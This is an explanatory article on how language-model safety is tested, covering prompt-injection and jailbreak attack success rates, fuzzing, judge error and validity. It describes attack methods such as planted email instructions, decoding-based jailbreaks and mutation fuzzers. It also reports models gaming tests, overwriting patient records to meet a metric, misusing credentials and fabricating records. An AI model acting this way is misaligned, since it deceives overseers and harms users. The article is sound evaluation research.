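# Behavioural evaluations and fixed-payload tests of language model safety: what each measures and how far each can be trusted

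## What the two kinds of test observe, and what makes a result valid

In a safety test, someone gives a language model chosen inputs and records whether it does something harmful or unauthorised. Language models produce text in reply to text, and many now also operate other software to search databases, edit files and send email. Developers, government institutes, academics and security companies test them before release. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, observes that every major AI laboratory now publishes safety evaluations before it deploys a model, and that regulators have begun to treat these evaluations as their main empirical basis for oversight.

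Nobody can test a model in every situation it will meet, so OpenAI, in an undated post on how it measures whether models behave as intended, describes its evaluations as proxies. Anyone reading a result therefore has to ask what the evaluation is a proxy for. Two widely used methods are proxies for different things. A *fixed-payload test* sends the same stored attack inputs to every model and scores the responses. A *behavioural evaluation* gives a model a realistic task, with no instruction to misbehave, and records what the model does and what it discloses.

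### One assistant, two tests

A furniture shop, invented for this example, uses a language model to answer its customers. The model can search the customer database and can read and send mail from the shop's account.

For the fixed-payload test, the tester writes an email in which a customer asks when a sofa will arrive. A line further down tells the assistant to forward the full customer list to an outside address. That line is the *payload*, the part of the input that carries the attack. In this technique, which security researchers call *prompt injection*, the attacker hides an instruction in material that the model will read while working. The tester stores two hundred such emails, sends them all to each model and counts how often the model forwards the list. The share of attacks that succeed is the *attack success rate*, or ASR.

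In the behavioural test, which has no attacker, an employee asks the assistant to answer Vera Holt, a customer who wants to know the status of her refund. Her file also holds the address and some medical details of another customer, Daniel Osei, because a colleague once merged two returns. The assistant doesn't need Osei's details for its reply. The tester reads the outgoing mail and scores whether it contains Osei's data.

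Both tests need a *harness*, the software around the model (prompts, tools, simulated users, limits on time or steps), and a *judge*, the person, rule or model that decides whether a response counts as a failure. Changing either can change the score even if the model stays the same. Kaur likewise argues that observed harm rates in general depend on the combination of model, procedure, scoring rule, threat model and sampling.

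The disclosure test has a close counterpart in practice. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes twelve routine tasks, such as customer support and staff onboarding, that the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea built without an attacker. The institutes deliberately left irrelevant data in the environment. The testers want to see which records the agent chooses to open and what it chooses to carry from them into an email.

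Evaluators often explain the contrast with the terms "capability" and "propensity". *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally defines a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. The shop's assistant can obviously paste an address into an email, but whether it tends to is an open question. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, lists "red-team testing" (adversarial probing for vulnerabilities) separately from propensity evaluations. Obeying a planted instruction is also a tendency, so the two categories overlap somewhat. A clearer difference between the methods is where the idea of misbehaving comes from, which in the injection test is the attacker's text.

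### What "voluntary" means

Evaluators call a disclosure in the behavioural test *voluntary* because neither the task nor an attacker told the model to make it. The tester supplies only an opportunity, such as Osei's data in Holt's file, or a pressure, such as a deadline or a sales target.

Strong pressure can blur the difference between giving a model an opportunity to disclose something and asking it to. "Please answer Holt" offers only an opportunity. "Answer her within the hour, our rating depends on it" adds pressure, but the model can still give a good reply. If Holt demands to know who received her sofa by mistake, and the employee writes that the case has to close today with a satisfied customer, no reply can satisfy her without Osei's name. The employee has then in effect requested the disclosure without explicitly asking for it.

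*Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) describes a scenario in which a policy forbids flights and the user asks for a trip that only a flight can complete before the deadline. In some of the paper's scenarios, no plan meets both the goal and the rule, so the correct answer is a justified refusal. A failure there shows how the model ranks a request against a rule when it cannot satisfy both. It is much weaker evidence about what the model does when it could easily complete the task within the rules.

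Pressure may not work as a weaker form of instruction, since it can produce violations that a direct order does not. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tests each scenario in a "mandated" variant, which orders the outcome, and an "incentivized" variant, which only attaches a performance measure to it. In a hospital-management scenario, the model Qwen3.6-27B honestly reported a below-target result under the mandate. When it was given a patient-satisfaction target instead, it overwrote the patient records and raised the lowest scores from 80–84 to 90–93. The proposed explanation is that an explicit order is easier to refuse because its conflict with the rules is conspicuous, while a metric narrows the model's attention to the number. This is one model in one scenario, but it shows that a tester cannot assume in advance which variant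 will produce worse behaviour.

Unclear wording can also produce "voluntary" violations. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave coding agents an instruction that named a goal (the work counts as accepted when all tests pass) and a means (write it according to the specification), while a test contradicted the specification. Five models cheated, in 88% of the runs later repeated with clearer wording. When the new wording stated which of the two took priority, cheating fell to 0% at every level of pressure. The 88% therefore largely reflects how models resolve an ambiguous instruction, though not entirely, because two Claude models followed the specification even under the original wording. A disclosure by the shop's assistant should be called voluntary only if the assistant's instructions state that privacy outranks a satisfied customer and the assistant can finish the task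 properly.

### Fixed or adaptive, attack or opportunity

Tests differ in whether the input stays the same whatever the model answers, or the tester revises it in response. They also differ in whether the input contains an attack or only an opportunity to misbehave. People often treat these two distinctions as one, but they are independent, so there are more kinds of test than the usual contrast between "red teaming" and "behavioural evaluation" suggests.

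| Source of the inputs | Inputs carry an attack | Inputs offer an opportunity or a pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Stored in advance | Fixed-payload test | Fixed behavioural scenario |
| Mutated from stored seeds | Fuzzing | Reworded variants of a scenario |
| Revised after each response | Adaptive red teaming | Auditor agents that rework the task |
| Supplied by real users | Attacks in live traffic | Ordinary use |

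*Fuzzing* is a term from software security for automated testing with a very large number of inputs, usually made by mutating a set of seed inputs. A fuzzer for the shop's assistant would take the line about the customer list and reword it, translate it or put it in a story. If it chooses mutations without using the assistant's responses, the result is close to a very large fixed-payload test. Many fuzzers instead keep the variants that came closest to succeeding and mutate those again. This makes the fuzzer an *adaptive attack*, so two models under test no longer receive the same inputs.

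Defences that block stored attacks can still fail against adaptive ones. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that PIGuard, a filter for injected instructions, blocked every stored attack on GPT-4o mini but let 28.0% through once the attack could adapt. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50.0% of the time against defences that stored attacks rarely beat. This second gap is probably smaller than it looks, because the stored attacks were tested on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on only 40, which the researchers had selected as vulnerable.

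A failed adaptive attack can also be very weak evidence of robustness. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a defence against prompt injection, reports trying a tool that optimises injected text against a given model. For most combinations of model and defence, the tool never succeeded, so it had no signal to improve on. The paper does not count this as evidence of robustness against adaptive attackers and limits its claims to stored injections. Counting trials is also a problem. On Kaur's account, an expert who sends a hundred probes, each shaped by the last answer, has run one trial, and a second independent trial requires starting afresh with a different operator or random seed.

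Adaptive tests do not have to include an attack in the sense used here. OpenAI describes auditor agents built from language models that change a task and its environment, observe what the target does and adjust the next attempt. These agents have found models using other people's credentials to finish a job and fabricating replacement records without telling the user. OpenAI turns confirmed findings into stored tests, so an item can move from the third row of the table to the first.

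When testers observe real use, they do not choose the inputs, so the distinction between fixed and adaptive tests does not apply. Most inputs are ordinary requests, and a few are attacks. OpenAI lists four drawbacks: the users and tasks keep changing, which makes models harder to compare; rare failures take a long time to appear; monitors miss some of them; and a safeguard that blocks an action also hides what the model would have done next.

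### Two estimands

Statisticians call the quantity in the world that a score estimates the *estimand*. For the fixed-payload test it is a probability of failure over some defined population of attacks. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write it in a form that simplifies to

$$\alpha = \Pr_{a \sim D}\left[\, s(L(a), a) = 1 \,\right]$$

Here $L$ is the model in its harness, $a$ is an attack drawn from the distribution $D$, and $s$ is the true criterion of failure, equal to 1 if the response is a failure. The tester has only $n$ stored attacks in place of $D$ and a judge $J$ in place of $s$. The attack success rate is the judge's average verdict, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i J(L(a_i), a_i)$.

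The quantity that the shop's customers care about is the rate of misbehaviour in use:

$$\beta = \Pr_{x \sim U}\left[\, h(L(x), x) = 1 \,\right]$$

where $x$ is an input drawn from the distribution $U$ of everything the assistant will actually receive, and $h$ marks a harmful response. In both formulas the probability covers the model's own randomness as well as the choice of input. The same prompt can produce a harmless answer thousands of times and then a harmful one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) contains many cases in which harmful outputs are rare for a given prompt and would still occur at the scale of deployment.

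The two quantities meet in a simple identity. Let $\pi$ be the share of real inputs that carry an attack, $\alpha_U$ the failure rate on the attacks that real attackers send, and $\gamma$ the failure rate on everything else. Then

$$\beta = \pi\,\alpha_U + (1 - \pi)\,\gamma$$

An invented example shows how loosely this ties $\alpha$ to $\beta$, even on the generous assumption that the stored attacks resemble the real ones. The shop receives a million emails, ten of which carry an attack. Model A obeys 20% of planted instructions and leaks data in one of every 10,000 ordinary replies, so it fails twice under attack and about 100 times in ordinary work. Model B obeys only 2% of planted instructions but leaks in five of every 10,000 ordinary replies, so it fails about 500 times in all. B's attack success rate is a tenth of A's, yet B fails about five times as often in use. You can also learn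 almost nothing from a count of failures in use about how the assistant would fare against an attacker. If A's ordinary leaks stay constant, raising its obedience to planted instructions from 0% to 100% changes the total only from 100 to 110. The count also ignores severity. One obeyed instruction to forward the customer list could do more damage than all the ordinary leaks together, so a test of $\alpha$ is still worth running when attacks are rare.

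Kaur gives a general argument that a test with no failures can be compatible with near-certain harm in use. If $n$ independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is at most $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$ at 95% confidence, which is 0.57% for 520 prompts and about 1.5% for the shop's two hundred emails. This bound holds for the distribution the prompts came from, but all the harm could come from inputs that the test almost never samples and that occur in almost every real use. In the shop, those inputs might be the merged files, which no stored email ever causes the assistant to open. Only an assumption linking the two distributions can rule this out, and Kaur's measurements suggest that the assumption needs defending. On one measure of textual similarity, prompts within two standard sets of harmful requests averaged 0.18, while the similarity between those prompts and 9,089 real user queries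 was 0.057. Kaur limits this finding to ordinary traffic. The stored prompts might still resemble what real attackers send, but there is no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

A behavioural evaluation is meant to measure $\beta$, or the ordinary-use part $\gamma$, but does not automatically do so, because its scenarios come from a designer and not from $U$. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* criticises single propensity scores because they shift with the mix of situations in the benchmark.

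*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) also faults many such tests for asking a model what it would do rather than putting it in a situation with consequences. If merged files turn up in half of the tester's scenarios but in only one in a thousand of the shop's real cases, the test score overstates the rate in use, perhaps by a lot, but can still rank two models correctly. To estimate $\beta$ directly, a tester has to draw inputs from real traffic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) did this by replaying the start of real conversations to a new model.

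### Reliability and validity

*Reliability* is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result. If 31 of the two hundred emails succeed on Monday and 12 on Tuesday, with the same model and harness, the test is unreliable. Reliability is easy to check, because a tester can sample a model as often as the budget allows. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) also counts stability across model versions as part of reliability, but a score may change between versions either because the test is unstable or because the model has changed.

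Validity concerns what the score is a score of. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, treat construct validity as the overarching notion and the other kinds as ways of assessing it. Applied to the shop:

- *Construct validity* is the degree to which a score reflects the property that the tester claims to measure. A low disclosure score should reflect care with other people's data, and it does not if the assistant merely failed to open the file.
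- *Content validity* is the degree to which the test items cover all the important aspects of that property. Two hundred emails that all demand the customer list leave out fraudulent refunds and instructions hidden in attachments.
- *Predictive validity* is the degree to which a score forecasts behaviour outside the test. The model that discloses least in the test should also disclose least in the shop's own mail over the following months.
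- *Ecological validity* is the degree to which the test resembles the real setting. A tidy file of ten lines is a poor likeness of an archive with years of forwarded threads.

In a July 2026 post on long-running models, OpenAI recommends that an evaluation reflect the distribution and length of runs in deployment. Even a realistic scenario can give an invalid result if the model recognises that it is being tested, which is called *evaluation awareness*, because it may then act differently from how it acts in deployment. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science uses a broader term, *external validity*, for whether test results carry over to real conditions, and notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to demonstrate it.

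A test can be perfectly reliable without measuring what it is meant to measure. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a tester who defines undesirable behaviour as any response containing the word "hibiscus". The definition is precise and every judge will agree on every case, but the score has no bearing on safety. Realistic versions are harder to spot. Suppose the shop's judge is a rule that searches outgoing mail for Osei's email address. It returns the same verdict every time, but it passes a reply that tells Holt her sofa went to the man at number 14 who has just had back surgery. Similarly, a model that has seen the two hundred stored emails in training will resist them on every run but may obey the first paraphrase it receives. In both cases, ten thousand repetitions would narrow the error bars, but the estimate would still be wrong.

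An agent that never sends mail would also get a perfect disclosure score. Baek and colleagues therefore marked a safety criterion "NA" whenever the agent never took the step that could have leaked data. They excluded those cases from the safety percentage and reported how often they occurred, which distinguishes an agent that handled the data well from one that never reached that step.

Many benchmarks lack such checks. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 53.4% offered evidence of construct validity, while 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) ties validity to the claim drawn from a score rather than to the benchmark itself. It first distinguishes claims about a criterion, which can be observed directly, from claims about a construct, which is an abstract property.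 "This model obeyed 12 of these 200 emails" needs little defence beyond a competent judge. To claim that "this model will leak less of our customers' data next year", one needs evidence that the score predicts future leaks. The claim "this model respects privacy" requires a definition of respecting privacy and a reason to think that a test using 200 emails on one narrow topic can measure it.

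## When attack success rates can be compared

People mostly use attack success rates to make comparisons, such as between a new model and its predecessor or between a new attack and older ones. Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for treating a difference between two rates as evidence about the models or the attacks. *Conceptual coherence* requires that the two rates estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare. *Measurement validity* requires that each rate is a good estimate of its quantity.

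They explain conceptual coherence with a drug trial. If 65% of patients survive on a new treatment and 40% on the old one, a statistician can ask whether the trial was large enough. But if the 65% were alive after two years and the 40% after three, a larger trial would only make both rates more precise. It still wouldn't show which treatment is better.

Most of the paper's examples are *jailbreaks*, which are changes to a harmful request, or to the model's settings, that get the model to comply when it would otherwise refuse. The same reasoning applies to the planted instructions in the furniture shop's mail.

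### From a safety concern to a score

The paper starts from a *threat model* with three parts:

- *Success criteria* are the $s$ in the earlier formula for $\alpha$, roughly what an expert would decide after reading the policy carefully.
- A *distribution of goals* fixes which harmful requests are of interest and how common each one is.
- *Conditions* fix the attacker's means, such as the number of attempts, access to the model's internals, and whether the attacker can tune the attack on the target itself.

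For the shop, the success criterion might be that any customer's data reaches an address the shop has not approved. The goals are what people who attack shops want, such as customer lists or fraudulent refunds. The conditions might let an outsider send ten emails without seeing the assistant's internal steps.

A tester then goes from a concern to a score in three steps. *Systematisation* turns a loose aim ("keep customer data safe") into a threat model. *Operationalisation* turns the threat model into something a computer can run, here the stored emails and a judge. *Execution* produces the number. Separating the steps helps the tester locate a fault. If the success criterion covers addresses but omits medical details, the fault is conceptual, and a better judge will not fix it. If the criterion is right but the judge misclassifies replies, the fault is measurement error, which the tester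 can estimate and partly correct.

Papers often don't say how they combine results from repeated attempts. An attack success rate (ASR) is usually the share of requests that were broken, not the share of attempts that worked, so a tester who tries fifty wordings of one request has to turn fifty verdicts into one. The tester can count a request as broken if any wording worked, or can pick the one wording that does best across all requests and report its rate. These rules give different quantities, but papers report both as "ASR". *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) compared the rate of an attack's best single configuration with the share of prompts that at least one configuration broke. Across two families of attacks and three models, the two figures differed by 18 to 33 percentage points.

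### How repeated attempts change the rate

Let $p_i$ be the probability that one attempt at request $i$ succeeds. If the attempts are independent, all $K$ of them fail with probability $(1-p_i)^K$. The expected share of $n$ requests on which at least one attempt succeeds is then

$$\text{ASR}_K = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\,1-(1-p_i)^K\,\right]$$

For $K=1$ this is the average of the $p_i$, the *one-shot* rate. If every request succeeds 5% of the time, the one-shot rate is 5% and the best-of-50 rate is $1-0.95^{50}$, or about 92%. If half of the requests succeed 10% of the time and the other half never do, the one-shot rate is still 5%, but the best-of-50 rate is only about 50%, because repeated attempts don't help with the other half. Two models with the same one-shot rate can therefore differ by more than 40 percentage points in their best-of-50 rates. For a given one-shot rate, the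 best-of-$K$ rate is highest when all requests are equally vulnerable and lowest when each request either always or never succeeds, because repetition then adds nothing.

Real attacks vary in how often they succeed. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, planted five kinds of malicious instruction in the working data of an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), the average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. If every attack had a 57% chance of success on each attempt, practically all of them would have succeeded within 25 attempts, so some must almost never work.

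Chouldechova and colleagues examined the effect using the 100 harmful requests in the MaliciousInstruct dataset. They sent each request, unaltered, to Meta's Llama 2 chat models with 7 and 13 billion parameters under 49 decoding configurations, and drew 49 responses for each combination. Decoding settings control how freely a model departs from its most probable next word. The best known is *temperature*. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most probable word.

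On the 13-billion-parameter model, the one-shot rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, while the best-of-49 rate climbed as the settings became more random. The distribution of the requests' success probabilities, $p_i$, explains the difference. With nearly deterministic settings, a request tends to succeed every time or never. More randomness lowered the success probability of many requests and raised that of others from practically zero to slightly above it. These changes roughly cancel in the one-shot average, but the best-of-49 rate rises because a request that succeeds 2% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 49 attempts.

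In 2023, Huang and colleagues compared their attack, generation exploitation, with an established attack called GCG. Generation exploitation leaves the request unchanged and varies the decoding settings. GCG searches for a string of odd characters that makes the model comply when the attacker adds it to the request. Huang and colleagues reported that generation exploitation succeeded on 89% of requests against the 13-billion-parameter model, and GCG on 31%. As Chouldechova and colleagues read the methods, the 31% is based on one response per request, taken after 500 steps of search, while the 89% is based on the best of 392 responses, eight from each of 49 configurations. A request with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a closer match would count GCG as successful if any of 392 strings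 from its own search had worked. The published figures therefore don't show which attack is better.

They object similarly to a large study by Chu and colleagues, which gave 17 jailbreak methods about fifty attempts per request but gave the plain requests only one. When they sent the study's 160 plain requests fifty times each to the smaller Llama 2 model at a temperature of 2.0, 83% succeeded at least once. In the original study, the best jailbreak reached 88%, and many others stayed below 60%.

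The 83% may be too high. It comes from a different judge, which Huang and colleagues had trained and had found to accept responses that consisted only of a placeholder or an end marker. A temperature of 2.0 also tends to produce broken text. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran a similar test at the more ordinary temperature of 0.8. They sent 50 plain harmful requests 100 times each to the same small model, which had refused all of them on a single attempt. A judge that only looks for refusal phrases counted all 50 requests as successful attacks. A language model that followed a published scoring guide counted 25, and the responses included incoherent or unrelated text. Repetition alone does seem to get past refusals, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the judge.

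More attempts can also reverse a ranking. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, tested an attack that randomly changes letters and capitals in the request. On one attempt against GPT-4.1-mini it did worse than a trained attack model, and by 15 attempts it had overtaken it. They model the $p_i$ with a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. One of its parameters, here called $a$, describes how many requests have a success probability close to zero. For large numbers of attempts, the share of requests still unbroken shrinks in proportion to $N^{-a}$, so a tester who has made $n$ attempts per request can extrapolate to $N$:

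$$1-\text{ASR}_N \approx (1-\text{ASR}_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{a}$$

With 60% of requests broken after 100 attempts and $a=0.4$, the formula gives 84% after 1,000. Across twelve combinations of attack, model and judge, predictions of this kind differed from the measured rate at 1,000 attempts by 1.66 percentage points on average. Using each request's observed success rate directly gave an average error of 12.04 points, partly because this assumes that a request never broken in 100 attempts never will be. The method assumes independent attempts, so it doesn't cover an attacker who learns from each answer.

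One remedy is to give every attack the same number of attempts. Nguyen and colleagues did this for two attacks on the model Vicuna. One attack had the model reword the request and could draw up to 25 responses, while the other wrapped the request in a science-fiction story and drew one. The rewording attack's success rate was 32 points higher under these conditions, but 50 points lower when both attacks could draw up to five responses. The new limit also cut the rewording attack from five parallel searches to one, so the number of responses is not the only possible cause of the reversal.

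*Fair ASR* (2026) points out that shared datasets and judges don't equalise the resources of different attacks, and argues for a common budget of calls to the target model. That suits an attacker who has to write to the shop and risks being noticed with every email. An attacker with a private copy of an open model is limited by computing time, and equal numbers of calls can involve very unequal amounts of computation, because GCG's search needs a lot of it before producing a single response. Conceptual coherence therefore can't always require equal numbers of attempts. Even comparing 392 cheap samples with one optimised string might be defensible as a test of what two attackers get for the same money, but then the researchers should report success per unit of cost.

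### How judge errors distort a difference

The derivation above assumed a perfect judge. A real judge has a *sensitivity* $t$, the share of true failures that it flags, and a *false-alarm rate* $f$, the share of harmless responses that it flags by mistake. If the true one-shot rate is $\alpha$, the tester will on average observe

$$\text{observed rate} = \alpha\, t + (1-\alpha)\, f$$

When true failures are rare, the second term dominates. The following numbers are invented:

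| Version | True rate | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 2% | 90% | 5% | 6.7% |
| Newer, judge errs as before | 1% | 90% | 5% | 5.9% |
| Newer, judge misreads its style | 1% | 90% | 7% | 7.8% |

The newer version is twice as safe, but the observed rate falls by less than one point because most of the responses the judge flags are harmless in both versions. If the newer version also explains its refusals at length, and the judge misclassifies a few more of them as compliance, the model appears to get worse.

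A mediocre judge can still rank two versions correctly if it has the same error rates on both. The false alarms then largely cancel, and the observed difference in one-shot rates is the true difference multiplied by $t-f$, which is 0.85 in the first two rows. Equal overall accuracy on the two versions is not enough. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both fail on half of all requests and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The observed rate is 46% for one system (sensitivity 76%, false alarms 16%) and 60% for the other (sensitivity 90%, false alarms 30%).

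Such errors can be large. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) checked several older judges on 100 labelled responses. One missed 74% of the jailbreaks, and another had a false-alarm rate of 23%. In the benchmark by Nguyen and colleagues, an attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic had a success rate of 96.0% when scored by a search for refusal phrases and 2.7% when scored by a language-model judge. They read the 50 final responses for Vicuna and found that 31 merely gave the request back in English, which the refusal search had wrongly counted as successes. For the science-fiction attack, a trained classifier found no successes and the language-model judge found 37.3%, and we can't tell which is more accurate without independent labels. In a fuzzing study described in the next section, human reviewers overturned most of the automated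 verdicts.

Judge errors distort comparisons most when they differ from model to model. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an attack paper in which a rule-based judge gave attack success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%, so the choice of judge decided which model looked safer. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected 6,642 human labels to measure such errors. On responses to plain harmful requests, one widely used judge was right 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of the time for the larger Gemma-27B. The difference between models is more informative than the low accuracies, which are probably lower than a tester would usually see because people labelled only responses that another automated judge had already flagged, which excluded obvious refusals.

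Judges built on language models also have a temperature setting, which makes their verdicts partly random. *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) counted a jailbreak as successful only if the judge called it harmful ten times out of ten. Raising the judge's temperature from 0 to 1 lowered the success rate by 15 to 54 points, depending on the configuration. The attacks stayed in the same order, which is some evidence that rankings are more robust than the success rates themselves, though the test set had only ten prompts. Two judges with the same instructions can also differ because they run on different models. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) therefore ran all its prompt-based judges on the same model.

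Repeated attempts raise the chance of a false alarm as well as the chance of a true success. A model that never does anything harmful, tested fifty times per request and scored by a judge with a 5% false-alarm rate, would show a 92% attack success rate if the false alarms were independent. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an attack based on sampling many variants had the highest success rate in one comparison, but the lowest after a correction for false alarms. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) had two people check 400 flagged responses and found that repeated sampling was often less exposed to false alarms than single attempts, because most successful runs contained several harmful responses and didn't depend on one doubtful verdict. Both findings can hold, because a model that breaks easily produces many true successes for each false alarm, while a well-defended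 model produces few. False alarms therefore distort results most for well-defended models, which are the ones developers most want to compare.

If the tester knows the judge's error rates, the formula can run backwards. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the standard correction, which in the notation used here is

$$\hat\alpha = \frac{\text{observed rate} - f}{t - f}$$

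In the table's last row, correcting the observed 7.8% with the right false-alarm rate of 7% recovers the true rate of 1%. A tester who kept the judge's 5% false-alarm rate from the older version would get 3.3% and conclude that the newer model had become more dangerous. At these low rates, the correction needs a lot of human work. To estimate a 5% false-alarm rate to within one percentage point, people would have to label about 1,800 harmless responses for each version, and an error of one point is as large as the difference the tester is trying to detect.

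### What a matched comparison supports

The argument against comparing attack success rates largely does not apply when a tester sends the same stored payloads to two versions of a model, with the same harness, settings and number of attempts, and has people check the judge on outputs from both versions. Because every payload goes to both versions, the tester can also pair the results by payload, which gives a more precise estimate of the difference, as a later section shows.

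Large differences in attack success rate can be detected even with a poor judge. Suppose the observed one-shot rate falls from 60% to 5%, and the tester knows only that the judge catches at least 80% of true failures and wrongly flags at most 10% of harmless responses. The true rate was then at least 55% before and is at most about 6% now. Judge error is a much stronger objection to a leaderboard whose entries differ by three points. A single confirmed failure proves that the failure can happen, whatever the rate, and Chouldechova and colleagues exempt red teaming done to show this from their criticism.

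Testing two versions of a model with the same procedure does not make their attack success rates comparable if only the newer version saw the payloads in training. An identical procedure is not strictly necessary for a fair comparison either. For example, comparing toxic speech in English and French fairly requires different test items and perhaps different judges, but the same definition of toxic speech.

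Even when models are tested on the same payloads, a difference in success rates may also not reflect a difference in safety. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten "political activities" prompts in the study by Chu and colleagues against OpenAI's usage policy. They found one whose answer would clearly violate the policy, seven borderline cases and two that were clearly harmless. The "adult content" prompts included a request for tips on using dating apps. A newer version of a model that refused to give dating advice would score as safer on such a set, when it had only become less useful. Comparisons between categories are even weaker, because nobody has calibrated the difficulty of the prompts. A higher success rate for political prompts than for violent ones may only mean that the political prompts were easier to answer harmlessly.

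Even a matched comparison on good payloads supports a claim only about attacks similar to the stored payloads. In CAISI's tests, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024 resisted previously tested hijacking attacks significantly better than its predecessor. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks against the upgraded model and tested them on held-out tasks. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest old one.

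The upgrade may have made the model harder to hijack despite the 81%. CAISI reports no equally determined effort to attack the older version, and new attacks might have hijacked it even more often. Comparing the upgraded version's 81% under new attacks with the older version's score on stored attacks would again break the condition of conceptual coherence. To find out which version is harder to hijack, a tester would have to give the same red team the same amount of time to attack each.

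## A fuzzing study checked by human reviewers

Writing attacks by hand is slow, so testers often use a fuzzer to produce them. *TurboFuzzLLM* (2025) sets out a complete fuzzing loop for jailbreaks, and the same loop would work for the furniture shop's mail:

1. The tester collects seeds, say twenty emails with planted instructions that have worked on other assistants, and puts them in a pool.
2. The fuzzer selects one email from the pool.
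3. It mutates the email, for example by rewording or shortening it.
4. It sends the new email to the assistant.
5. A judge decides whether the assistant leaked the customer list.
6. If it did, the new email joins the pool, and the fuzzer can mutate it again later.

The loop stops when the fuzzer has reached every attack goal or used up its budget of queries.

Fuzzers for ordinary software mutate inputs by changing bytes or characters at random, which would turn most emails into gibberish. *GPTFUZZER* (2023), an early fuzzer for language models, therefore used a language model to rewrite inputs. This also adds variety, because the same rewriting instruction can produce a different text from the same seed each time.

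Selection can be random or can favour promising seeds. *PROMPTFUZZ* (2024) uses a score that is high for seeds with a good success rate and for seeds that the fuzzer has rarely tried. The textbook form of this score is

$$\bar r_i + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_i}}$$

where $\bar r_i$ is the success rate of seed $i$ so far, $n_i$ is the number of times the fuzzer has selected it, $N$ is the total number of selections, and $c$ sets how much weight neglected seeds get.

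A fuzzer can also learn from failed attacks. Conventional fuzzers keep inputs that make a program run code it hasn't run before. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *VeriGrey*, point out that this works poorly for an agent built on a language model, because the agent runs the same code whether the model calls a tool that reads a file or one that changes it. Their fuzzer records the sequence of tools the agent uses and keeps inputs that produce a new one. On a standard set of agent tasks, with GPT-4.1 as the agent's model, they report a 33% gain in finding vulnerabilities over a baseline without this feedback.

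Feedback from the target model helps a tester find failures but makes them harder to count. A fuzzer that uses this feedback concentrates its queries where attacks have already worked, so its success rate depends heavily on the search. It can also multiply the judge's mistakes, because when the judge wrongly counts an email as a success, the fuzzer returns it to the pool and generates new emails from it. A fuzzer that doesn't use feedback probably finds fewer failures per query, but it gives every model the same inputs.

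### From documented claims to confirmed failures

In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) built LEST, a fuzzer that ignores responses. They wanted to know whether a model still behaves as its developer says it does when a request is reworded. Their specifications were the *system cards*, or published safety reports, of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The study covered three topics: mental health and self-harm, violent and other harmful content, and fairness and bias.

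Software extracted 178 candidate statements from the cards, and three of the researchers agreed that 56 of them were claims about the model. Only 29 of these could be tested by sending prompts. Most of the others concerned internal workings or evaluations that an outsider cannot repeat. A refusal that turned into compliance would count against 11 of the 29 claims. It wouldn't count against a claim that models occasionally comply with extreme misuse attempts, for example, because that claim allows for some compliance.

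The seeds were 97 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench, a public set of 440. LEST can mutate a request in seven ways. It can replace words with near-synonyms, insert or delete an adjective or adverb, change the first person to the third or the reverse, paraphrase the whole request, or swap one identity group for another. Each new request had to be grammatical, reasonably natural and different enough from its seed. It also had to stay close to the seed in meaning, except after an identity swap. The researchers ran the fuzzer five times for 20 minutes each and kept 1,836 varied requests. They sent these to both models, which made the study a fixed-payload test with machine-generated payloads.

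Claude Opus 4.8 refused 94 of the 97 original requests and GPT-5.5 refused 93. The researchers counted a candidate failure whenever a model refused the original request but complied with a mutated version. Three automated classifiers (WildGuard, Qwen3Guard and GuardReasoner) labelled each response, and by majority vote they flagged 312 candidates.

Three researchers then reviewed every candidate. They checked whether the mutated request kept the harmful intent of the original and whether the response complied. Only 19 of the 312 candidates (6.1%) passed both checks.

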